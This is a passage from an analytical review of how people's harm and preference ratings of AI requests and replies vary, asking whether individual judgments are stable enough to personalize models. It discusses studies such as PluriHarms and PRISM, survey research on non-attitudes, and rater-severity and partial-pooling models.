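Raters gave higher scores to requests involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and lower scores to those involving social or psychological harm. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often tended to give higher scores, while male, liberal and more educated raters tended to give lower ones.

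Li and colleagues also tested whether raters' traits change how they react to particular kinds of requests. For example, liberal raters gave more weight to child harm than conservative raters did. These interactions are the closest the regressions come to measuring personal patterns, but all of them were tiny. The largest coefficient was 0.036, so when a trait and a request feature are both one standard deviation above average, their interaction moves the score by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation.

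### What the small trait effects mean

The R² of 0.023 is a share of all the variance, including the large part that comes from some requests being worse than others, so its small size does not show that individuals barely differ. Li and colleagues also make this point. In the previous section's invented example, the person term and the day's mood together make up 19% of the variance in a single sitting, so even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted every rater's average score could not have an R² above 0.19.

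Traits used in this way also do not measure personal patterns. A rater's age or education is the same for all 150 requests, so it can raise or lower all of that rater's scores but cannot explain why the rater objects to one request and not another. The same is true of combinations of traits, such as being both educated and empathetic. Two raters with identical questionnaire answers may also judge a request differently because of something that happened to one of them. The trait results therefore do not show how much individuals differ.

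Even the small trait effects may be overstated. As Li and colleagues describe them, the trait models had a random effect for requests but none for raters. When Maurer and colleagues corrected the same omission in other data, the demographic effects were no longer statistically significant. The model with combinations also kept 24 predictors for only 100 raters. On average, 24 meaningless traits would account for about a quarter of the differences among 100 people's average scores by chance, so some of the rise from 0.023 to 0.069 is probably chance too.

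These regressions can't show whether the differences last, because no rater scored the same request twice. Li and colleagues write that systematic disagreement in their data "is not simply 'noise.'" Their evidence supports this only for the small part of the disagreement that traits predict, and the rest may be perspective or noise.

### Predicting individual raters

Personalization gives a stronger test, because a model can learn from a person's ratings without knowing their traits. Li and colleagues fitted several systems to each rater's scores on 100 of the requests and tested them on the other 50. For comparison, they fitted the systems to all raters' average scores. The table gives the mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and actual scores), converted here to points on the 100-point scale.

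| Method | Fitted to the individual | Fitted to the average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst, which weighs a request's likely harms and benefits | 31.1 | 36.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with a written profile of values | 23.3 | 26.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 with the 100 past ratings | 19.6 | 25.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 with the 100 past ratings | 19.5 | 25.6 | 6.1 |

GPT-4.1 had an error of 26.3 with no examples, so adding the average ratings hardly helped. Adding one person's ratings reduced the error of every general-purpose model that Li and colleagues tested by 3 to 6 points. The written profiles helped less, although they were based on the same 100 ratings, so the summaries evidently left out useful information. Choosing past ratings of requests similar to the one in question helped when the models were given only 10 or 20 ratings, but made no difference with 50.

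These gains overstate the benefit of personalization because the models were not very good at predicting the consensus. Shi and colleagues calculate that a system giving everyone the same prediction would have an error of at least 20.6. GPT-5 with a person's past ratings beat that limit by only about one point. Newer models do better. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Kimi K3 with a person's past ratings reached an error of 16.8, almost four points below the limit.

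The raters must therefore have been consistent in some way across requests, since a model could not have learned anything useful from random answers. But the 100 ratings a model learned from and the 50 it had to predict all came from the same hour. If a rater was irritable that day and scored everything 10 points higher, the model would have learned this from the first set and predicted the second more accurately as a result. The gain also combines a rater's general leaning with their personal pattern.

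### Psychiatrists rating mental-health replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) studied experts, whose disagreements are less easily explained by poor training or carelessness than those of ordinary raters. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, including potential harm, empathy and how clearly the reply set out the limits of an AI. Before rating the replies, they spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing their differences.

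The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.27, so differences between the replies accounted for only about 27% of the variance in the ratings. This is the stricter of the two coefficients in the previous section, so differences in raters' overall severity count as disagreement. The psychiatrists differed most on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on replies about ADHD.

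In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different approach. The first mainly considered whether a reply could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold one might make them close the chat. The third stressed cultural context and how little an AI can know about a user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical frameworks, and that an average of the three ratings doesn't represent the judgment of any of the psychiatrists.

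The best evidence for this view comes from ratings of how well replies acknowledged the limits of an AI, where the correlation was just 0.09. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while the first gave scores from 3 to 5. The third explained that a high score required the reply to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. For the first, a reply only had to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. A mood or a few misread words could hardly produce the same score 332 times, so this looks like a real difference in standards.

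The evidence from the other scales is less certain. Jafari and colleagues attribute the remaining 73% of the variance to disagreement and measurement error together, and they acknowledge that they cannot assess how consistent each psychiatrist was, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once. The interviews can't establish this either, since a psychiatrist may sincerely hold a principle but apply it unevenly, or may arrive at the principle only when asked to explain a set of scores. The clearest difference also concerned a standard for nearly all replies, which a developer could follow with one rule, without learning the psychiatrist's reactions to particular replies.

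### From representing people to following them

The argument against majority labels can hold even if individuals are inconsistent. Suppose a developer asks the same 100 people about a joke every week, and each time 30 of them find it harmful. A "safe" label leaves out their objections whether or not they are the same 30 people each time, and the developer may have good reason to add a warning for everyone. Personalization helps only if they are mostly the same people. If a different 30 object each week, a model that hides the joke from last week's 30 will mostly hide it from people who no longer mind.

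Evidence about groups does not settle whether individual judgments are stable. The average rating of 1,000 women or 1,000 conservatives can stay steady from month to month while many of them change their answers, because the changes cancel out. A developer could rely on such an average to represent the group and still fail to predict one member's next answer.

Some perspectivists do address consistency. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking whether annotators agree with themselves, to remove careless ones without discarding minority opinions. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) warns that labels also vary because annotators misinterpret the task or the text. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. They also write that annotators have "stable individual preferences," but much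 of the evidence they cite links ratings to personality, values or identity.

Personalizing a model to individual users assumes more than such links show. When a user's rating of an item differs from the consensus, it must differ in the same direction, and by a similar amount, when the user rates that item again on another day. PluriHarms cannot test this directly. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of inconsistency in its ratings by comparing raters' scores for similar requests, but differences in wording can justify different scores.

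## The view that many harm ratings are not settled preferences

Perspectivists debate how to represent people's different preferences, but they usually assume that the ratings express preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology to argue that many ratings do not, especially when the question concerns values. They still expect most people's choices to be stable when one reply is plainly better than another.

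### Opinions that people do not hold

The oldest part of the argument comes from political science. In the late 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans several times about the same policies, usually about two years apart. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Party loyalty was far steadier than opinion on any policy.

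Gradual changes of mind could not explain these results. If people had slowly changed their views, their answers in the third interview should have resembled those in the second more than those in the first, but the first interview predicted the third as well as the second did. The only plausible explanation Converse found was that some people had firm opinions that never changed and everyone else answered at random. Answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power fitted this account almost perfectly. Answers to the other questions fitted it less well, and Converse supposed that a small number of people had really changed their minds on those.

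Researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The same person can have a firm view on one subject and none on another. Converse found that people who had brought up a controversy without prompting gave answers about it that were almost as stable as party loyalty.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), the political scientist Christopher Achen estimated how much vague questions and answer options blur people's responses, and he attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to this vagueness. Converse had already objected that the same questions worked well for people who cared about the issue. The dispute is still open, and *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* describes it as a question of whether citizens lack preferences or researchers use flawed surveys.

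Agreement rates alone can't show whether some people have firm opinions and the rest answer at random, or everyone has a moderate leaning. On a question with two possible answers, if 30% of people have firm opinions and 70% answer at random, 65% will give the same answer twice (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5). The same 65% would result if each person leaned toward one answer and gave it about 77% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). A third interview doesn't help, because in either case 47.5% of people would answer the same way all three times.

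The two accounts have different consequences for personalization. If most people are choosing at random, a model should follow the 30% with firm views and give everyone else the consensus. If everyone leans one way or the other, it should adjust a little for each user, and asking more questions would make the adjustment more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues write that someone who prefers one reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides slight evidence that preferences vary in strength in this way. Ten people compared pairs of replies again after three days, and they repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.

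### Judgments formed while answering

A person's answers can also be consistent and still depend on how the question was asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed a long series of experiments on this problem in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one, he and Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets, using 25-cent chips.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
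| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the riskier one. People seem to focus on the amounts of money when they name a price and on the odds when they choose. When researchers in another study replaced the money with prizes such as a dinner for two, the rate of these reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

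Economists who doubted the finding raised the stakes and changed the procedure, but the reversals persisted. The reversals disappeared only in markets where people repeated the same decision, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. People who rate harm on a scale get no feedback and face no penalty for inconsistency.

Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Such preferences are systematic, since nearly all the reversals in the casino study went the same way. A gambler might well have named the same prices again the next day. Repeating a question can therefore fail to reveal that a preference was constructed, so an investigator also has to change the wording or the method of asking.

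### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas in a classification of ratings, with a way of recognizing each kind and a recommendation for handling it.

| Kind of response | Where the rating comes from | How to recognize it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Ratings of the same item vary widely, even when there is little to judge | Drop it or give it less weight |
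| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out | Ratings change when the wording does | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task, misuses the scale or doesn't read the item | Ratings make no sense, or depend on the order of presentation | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Ratings hold up over time and across wordings, and fit the rater's related views | Train on it, and personalize if people differ |

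For numerical scales, they suggest a simple measure of consistency:

consistency = share of repeated items on which a rater's two scores differ by no more than 15 points out of 100

An investigator can measure how consistently a rater scores items when they are repeated later, reworded, or presented in a different order. The investigator can also check whether the rater's scores correlate across different items that involve the same value. None of these checks would catch someone who consistently misreads the question.

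In the variance model, non-attitudes add to the residual, while constructed preferences add to the interactions between people and context. The classification also assigns a cause to each response, which is harder because low consistency over time can mean either that the rater has no preference or that they construct a new one each time. To decide between these, Ghafouri and colleagues classify a changed rating as a non-attitude if they cannot think of a preference that anyone might hold about the item.

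### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on two existing datasets. One was PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), which contains conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening messages, some on any topic they liked and others on their values or on something controversial. Up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to participants. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two replies at each turn. The ratings therefore measure how much people liked a reply, not how harmful they found it.

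In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings that the same person had given to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. But they report that the median rater's scores differed this much on 56.4% of pairs, and conclude that the typical rater is often inconsistent.

The overall rate is probably below the median because the two were calculated from different sets of pairs, although a few raters with many steady pairs could also cause the gap. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report a much larger set for the same similarity threshold, with 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% differ by at least 15 points. The median of 56.4% fits this larger set. It contains about 31 pairs per rater, which is unlikely to result from participants repeating themselves, since they wrote only about 18 messages each. But each participant opened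 about five conversations, and four replies to each opening message make six pairs, or about 30 pairs per participant. The larger set therefore seems to consist mainly of different models' replies to the same message. Scoring those replies differently doesn't show inconsistency, because the task was to say which were better.

The smaller set has a milder version of this problem. Of the 136 pairs with diverging scores, 65 had identical prompts and replies, and in 44 of those both replies came from the same model. Only these 44 are clear cases of a person rating the same thing differently. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases as follows.

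| Kind of response | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

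These percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the 44 cases because the scores had changed. Calculating a rate of instability would also require knowing how many identical repeats received similar scores. One erratic person can strongly affect the results in so small a sample, since the three scores for "Hello" make three pairs.

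The mix of topics matters even more for personalization. All 25 non-attitudes concerned either generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified none of them as non-attitudes. They cite the close link between content and type as support for their classification, but some link was bound to appear because they used the content to decide the type.

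The time between the ratings is also unclear. The PRISM task took an average of 70 minutes, so a repeat could have come only minutes later. Some identical replies may even have appeared together, because a model that gives two replies to a greeting can easily produce the same one twice. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50, which might mean that the rater set one slider and left the other near the middle. The 44 cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to identical text, but not whether their judgments would stay the same from one day to the next.

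In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave. Ninety-two percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, this was an easy test, because people readily accept a view presented as their own. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

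The participants' judgments of particular conversations were less consistent than their general statements. After talking with four models at once, they ranked the models and scored each one in the same sitting. They ranked their highest-scoring model first in only 68.8% of cases. Ties and careless answers may explain part of the mismatch, but Slovic's work would predict such a mismatch when the method of asking changes.

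The follow-up also tested personalization directly. One of the four models was trained on each participant's own ratings from 2023, and another was trained on everyone's ratings together. Participants preferred the personalized model's first reply in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. On the 100-point scale, the personalized model's advantage was about 1.5 points. This small advantage could mean that many of the old preferences were unstable, but it could also mean that people mostly like the same things or that the training method captured little of each person's preferences.

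### Similar requests in PluriHarms

For judgments of harm, Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in PluriHarms. These pairs gave 673 observations, each consisting of one rater's scores for the two requests in a pair. In 240 observations (36%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

Different scores are sometimes correct, though. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent, but in the other four they considered one request more harmful. For example, asking how to win the trust of children under 12 online is worse than asking the same about teenagers of 14 to 16. In 106 observations, the rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues classify these ratings as consistent in their detailed analysis, but the 36% figure includes all of them.

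Clear mistakes were less common. In 31 of the 392 observations (7.9%) for the four unequal pairs, the rater scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that such raters had no real view, although the raters might instead have misread the scale.

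The three equivalent pairs are more relevant to whether a judgment stays the same when the wording changes. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of observations, but the results varied considerably between pairs.

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
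| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The most dramatic case is in the reactor pair, where a rater gave one version 100 and the other 0. But raters as a group scored the version about ignoring alarms 15 points higher than the version about getting the most power out of the reactor, which may sound less like sabotage. Whether people were right to treat the two differently or the wording misled them, a shift that many raters share is weak evidence about whether each of them has a stable view.

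Whether the app requests are equivalent is also debatable, because only one includes an assurance that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses. In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar assurance as a reason for a lower score. Even so, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points between the app requests while the averages were nearly the same, so the large changes must have gone in both directions. This is the study's best evidence that individual harm ratings are fragile. It doesn't show that the wording caused the changes, because some raters might have changed their scores just as much on seeing the identical request again.

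One researcher alone decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues call for independent checks. In their small survey, 15 people rated two rewritten pairs. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between versions, yet only about 13% of participants (two people) changed any score by 15 points or more, and it is hard to see how they could have moved the average that far.

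### Inconsistent raters and lenient raters

Ghafouri and colleagues go on to argue that inconsistency biases the consensus. To measure it for each rater, they grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were picked at random

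A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all requests. Most raters had average ratios below 1. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's. Across all raters, the ratio and the average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters make the consensus more permissive.

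But the ratio measures how widely a person's scores spread over different requests, not whether the person would give the same scores again. PluriHarms includes milder and more serious requests on the same subject. A rater who carefully distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who gives everything about self-harm a 90, but the careful rater could still repeat every score a week later.

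Strict raters may also seem more consistent partly because the scale stops at 100. Suppose a lenient rater gives five requests about self-harm 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A rater who sees the same differences but is 40 points stricter would give 90 to the mildest and 100 to the rest. The variance is 200 for the lenient rater and 16 for the strict one. Dividing by each rater's overall variance only partly corrects for this, because the strict rater still has room to vary on less serious themes.

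Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 11.3% of requests, not the 18.6% given in the study's best-known result. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Panels from the less consistent half differed on another 11 requests. The 18.6% figure matches the two counts added together (28 of 150), but only the first count measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

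Even that effect may have little to do with stability. The more consistent half of the raters was also stricter, and choosing stricter raters will lead to more borderline requests being judged harmful. With such small panels, some verdicts would also change by chance, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen halves.

They also found that raters' demographics, politics, experience of toxicity online and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not identify unreliable raters from a questionnaire. In their statistical model, the ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008). This resembles Converse's finding that people have firm views on some subjects and not on others. Another possible explanation is that the requests on some themes ranged more widely in seriousness, which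 would raise everyone's ratio.

### Replies, and how they fare for a single user

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections to their argument. Most were made with the consensus in mind, and they have different implications when a model has to follow one person.

Existing statistical models estimate how noisy each rater and item is, and developers could use them to discount unreliable ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a single measure of noise cannot distinguish a rater with no view from one whose view depends on the wording, though the two need different treatment. A good noise model could still help a lot with personalization. In the earlier example, a user gave 20 to a request with a consensus score of 62, and the best prediction of their next score was 39. If the model learned that this user was only guessing about the subject, it would ignore the 20 and predict 62,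 which is the right way to handle a non-attitude.

To learn this, however, the model needs repeated ratings of the same request in different wordings. Otherwise it will rely on a constructed preference that reappears only when the request is worded the same way.

Another defense of current practice is that inconsistencies average out over many ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that an effect of wording does not average out if it pushes most raters in the same direction. Random variation does average out, but only in the consensus rating. In the invented example, the unstable part of a single rating has a standard deviation of about 16 points. This falls to 1.6 in an average over 100 raters, but remains 16 for one user's rating of one item. A system can learn how strict a user is by averaging many of their ratings, but it cannot learn what they think of a particular request this way.

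Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings than missing preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks and respond consistently to clear-cut items. But these checks remove only people who are careless throughout, not those whose attention lapses occasionally. The person who gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt must have had such a lapse. A personalized model will go wrong either way. The remedy differs, though, because asking again can recover a distracted user's opinion but won't help if the user has none.

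The objection about cost is more serious for personalization than for ordinary data collection. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session, and estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to judge one person's consistency. At those rates, a person would have to give roughly 200 to 400 ratings. Paid raters can do that, but few users would. The hate-speech filter of Gajewska and colleagues relies fully on a user's profile after 100 answers.

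It would be cheaper to measure stability on a paid panel, topic by topic, and personalize only on topics where people's answers are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how common unstable ratings are in larger datasets, or whether filtering them out would produce a better reward model.

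## The view that only a general leaning is stable

People who take an intermediate view share the doubts of Ghafouri and colleagues about single ratings, but they think a person's overall strictness lasts, or at least their strictness about a kind of content such as violence or insults. Even if a user's score for one request is little better than a guess, a hundred scores can show that the user is stricter than most people.

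A model built on this view would keep the consensus ranking of requests and change only the score above which it refuses them. Suppose it normally refuses requests with an average harm score above 60. For a user who typically scores requests 17 points below average, it would refuse only those with an average score above 77. If the user flagged a joke, the model would treat the flag as evidence of how strict the user is, not as a reason to avoid that joke.

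### Many verdicts and one verdict

The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. A single exam question shows little about what a pupil knows, because a lucky guess can decide the answer. A test of fifty questions shows much more, since luck mostly cancels out while the pupil's knowledge affects every answer.

Strictness works the same way. When a user rates n different items at one sitting, their reactions to single items partly cancel out, but the day's mood does not, because all the ratings share it. With the invented variances (150 for the general leaning, 20 for the mood and 430 for everything tied to single items), this gives:

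reliability of the general leaning = 150 / (150 + 20 + 430/n)

For a user's view of one particular item, the wanted variance is 330 and the error is 270. Ratings of other items reveal nothing about the user's special reaction to this one. The user has to rate it again, on m separate days:

reliability of the view of one item = 330 / (330 + 270/m)

| Number of ratings | General leaning (different items, one sitting) | View of one item (same item, separate days) |
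|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column is higher in every row, but each figure in it covers only one item. A user would need to give 400 ratings to rate 100 requests four times each, while 50 ratings measure a leaning that applies to every request.

Psychometricians call this kind of planning a decision study. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explain in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* that researchers first estimate the sources of variance and then work out which design would keep the error small. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats a coefficient of 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals. In the invented example, a user reaches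 0.80 with 25 ratings at one sitting or 16 over two days. Reaching 0.90 takes about 65 ratings over two days, and is impossible at one sitting no matter how many ratings the user gives.

These numbers depend heavily on how much people really differ in strictness. If the variance of the general leaning were 75 instead of 150, the same 25 ratings would give a reliability of only 0.67.

### Estimating a rater's severity

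Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied this approach to hate speech. They had 11,143 people in the United States rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each person rated 26 comments, taking a median of 49 minutes. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanized a group or supported violence.

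Kennedy and colleagues analyzed the answers with an item response model, a type of model that testing experts use to separate the difficulty of questions from the ability of the people who answer them. Their version also includes the rater. It predicts which of two neighboring answers a rater will choose, such as "agree" or "strongly agree":

log(probability of the more hateful answer / probability of the less hateful answer) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − difficulty of the step

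A question is difficult if only very hateful comments score high on it, as with the question about genocide. The last term allows some steps on the answer scale to be harder to take than others. "Severity" is used as in exam grading, where a severe examiner gives low marks, so a rater with high severity gives low hate scores and is lenient toward the comments.

If one rater is equally likely to agree or strongly agree that a comment is insulting, a rater whose severity is one unit lower will choose "strongly agree" over "agree" about 73% of the time. The model applies the same one-unit difference to every comment and every question. It has no term for a rater who tolerates most insults but objects to one particular joke, so it treats that objection as chance.

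Since raters saw different comments, a high average could come from a strict rater or an unusually hateful batch. To tell these apart, Kennedy and colleagues assigned each comment to several people and included six comments from a shared reference set in everyone's batch. The overlaps link all the raters in one network, so the model can compare two people even if they rated none of the same comments.

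Kennedy and colleagues want each rater to interpret the questions consistently, so that the rater's severity sums up their style of rating. They do not expect raters with different severities to agree. The severities had a reliability of 0.94, which is high for 26 comments.

However, the figure describes a single session, so it counts the day's mood as part of a rater's severity. In the invented example, the comparable figure after 26 items is 0.91, but the reliability of the lasting leaning is only 0.80. Asking ten questions about each comment probably inflates the result too, because the model treats a rater's 260 answers as separate pieces of evidence, although misreading one comment is likely to change several of them.

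The data also cannot show that severity is the only stable thing about a rater. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team removed raters whose answers were much more or much less scattered than the model predicted. This screening, along with checks on speed, location and other signs of poor work, left 8,472 of the 11,143 raters. It catches people who click at random, but it could also remove people with firm and unusual opinions about particular comments, because their answers would look scattered too.

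Kennedy and colleagues trained a neural network that takes a comment's text and a severity value and predicts how a rater of that severity would answer. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a developer could then get lenient or strict scores by changing the severity value.

A rater's severity may still depend on how the questions are asked. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate comments from the same dataset. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. When they reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the models did so significantly less readily. The odds that one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, would choose the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by nearly half. Language models may react to question order more than people do, but a similar effect in people would be a problem for this view. Collecting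 more ratings in the same format would not remove the effect, because it would push all of a rater's answers in the same direction.

### Moving from the consensus toward the user

A system has to predict a user's scores before it has collected 25 ratings. Partial pooling is a compromise between using only the consensus and relying entirely on the user's few ratings. The estimate starts at the consensus and moves toward the user's own ratings as more come in.

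*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of this type to study 252 people's safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The model includes a personal baseline for each rater but treats all the baselines as coming from one population, so its estimate for a rater with little data is close to the average.

In the invented example, the calculation begins with the gap between each of the user's scores and the consensus score for that item. The system averages these gaps and multiplies the average by a weight, which is the reliability of the general leaning:

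estimated leaning = 150 / (150 + 20 + 430/n) × average gap

Before the user rates anything, the estimated leaning is zero and the system predicts the consensus score. Suppose the user's ratings then average 20 points below the consensus. The estimated leaning would be −5 after one rating, −14 after 10 and −17 after 50. For a new request with a consensus score of 62, the system would predict 57, 48 and 45. Even after thousands of ratings in one sitting, the estimate would level off at about −18, because the user may have been in a lenient mood.

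The weight can also depend on how much the user's own gaps vary. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a study of grading, lets a rater's severity vary from one case to the next and estimates the size of this variation for each rater. If a user's gaps had twice the usual variance (860 instead of 430), 10 ratings would get a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.70. The grading study interprets this variation as inconsistency, but it could also come from firm opinions about particular cases. Either cause makes the average less certain, so the distinction doesn't matter for estimating the general leaning.

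*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* shows the risk of fitting a setting to a few answers without pooling. The 2021 study had 17,280 people rate about 20 comments each and say which ones they wouldn't want to see. It then found the cutoff on an automatic toxicity score that best matched each person's answers. For 21.6% of people, the best cutoff was zero, which would hide everything. People who didn't want to hide any comments got the highest possible cutoff. Some people in both groups may want such extreme settings, but 20 comments are weak evidence, and partial pooling would have kept their cutoffs closer to everyone else's.

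The personal cutoffs raised average accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68, but the study chose and tested each cutoff on the same comments. The starting accuracy was also very low. Even among comments that people found at least slightly toxic, they wanted to hide only 37%, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right about the other 63%.

Partial pooling can also estimate a user's view of one request. Suppose a generally lenient user and a generally strict user have each rated 50 items in one sitting, and both gave a score of 20 to the request with a consensus of 62.

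| | Lenient user | Strict user |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap over 50 ratings | −20 | +20 |
| Estimated general leaning | −17 | +17 |
| Gap on this request | −42 | −42 |
| Part of that gap beyond the user's average | −22 | −62 |
| Estimated personal pattern (42% of that part) | −9 | −26 |
| Predicted next score | 36 | 53 |

The 42% is the personal pattern's share of the remaining variance (180/430), and the rest is residual. The same score of 20 leads to different predictions because it fits the lenient user's other ratings much better.

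A system that modeled only general leanings would leave out the personal pattern. It would predict 45 for the lenient user and 79 for the strict one, even though the strict user has just scored the request at 20. This would be sensible if the 20 was a mistake. But if the user meant it, the system would keep refusing a request that the user considers nearly harmless, no matter how often they repeated the rating.

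### Marking the same words but choosing different labels

Under the severity model, people see much the same thing in a comment but differ in how bad it has to be before they call it hateful. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found some support for this in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified their choice.

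Raters disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), every rater chose either "hate speech" or "offensive." Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words each pair of raters marked in these 405 posts. They divided the number of words both raters marked by the number at least one marked, so a score of 1 means the two marked exactly the same words.

The average overlap in the words that paired raters marked was 0.586 when they chose different labels and 0.568 when they chose the same label, a difference well within chance. Of the pairs with different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of at least 0.5, and a noticeable share marked identical words. If disagreements arose mainly because one rater overlooked a slur or misread the post, raters who chose different labels should have marked different words more often. More likely, many of them noticed the same words but applied different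 thresholds when choosing a label.

This does not show that each person's threshold is stable. A rater who wavers between "offensive" and "hate speech" might mark the same slur every time but choose the label almost at random. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three raters per post, they cannot separate real differences in thresholds from noise. Two people who find a post equally harmful may also label it differently because they define "hate speech" differently.

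A better test would check whether the same people keep choosing the harsher label on different posts. HateXplain has enough data for this, because 106 of its annotators labeled at least 50 training posts each. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model on these annotators' labels, with a separate output for each person, but they averaged the outputs to make predictions and did not report how individual thresholds compared.

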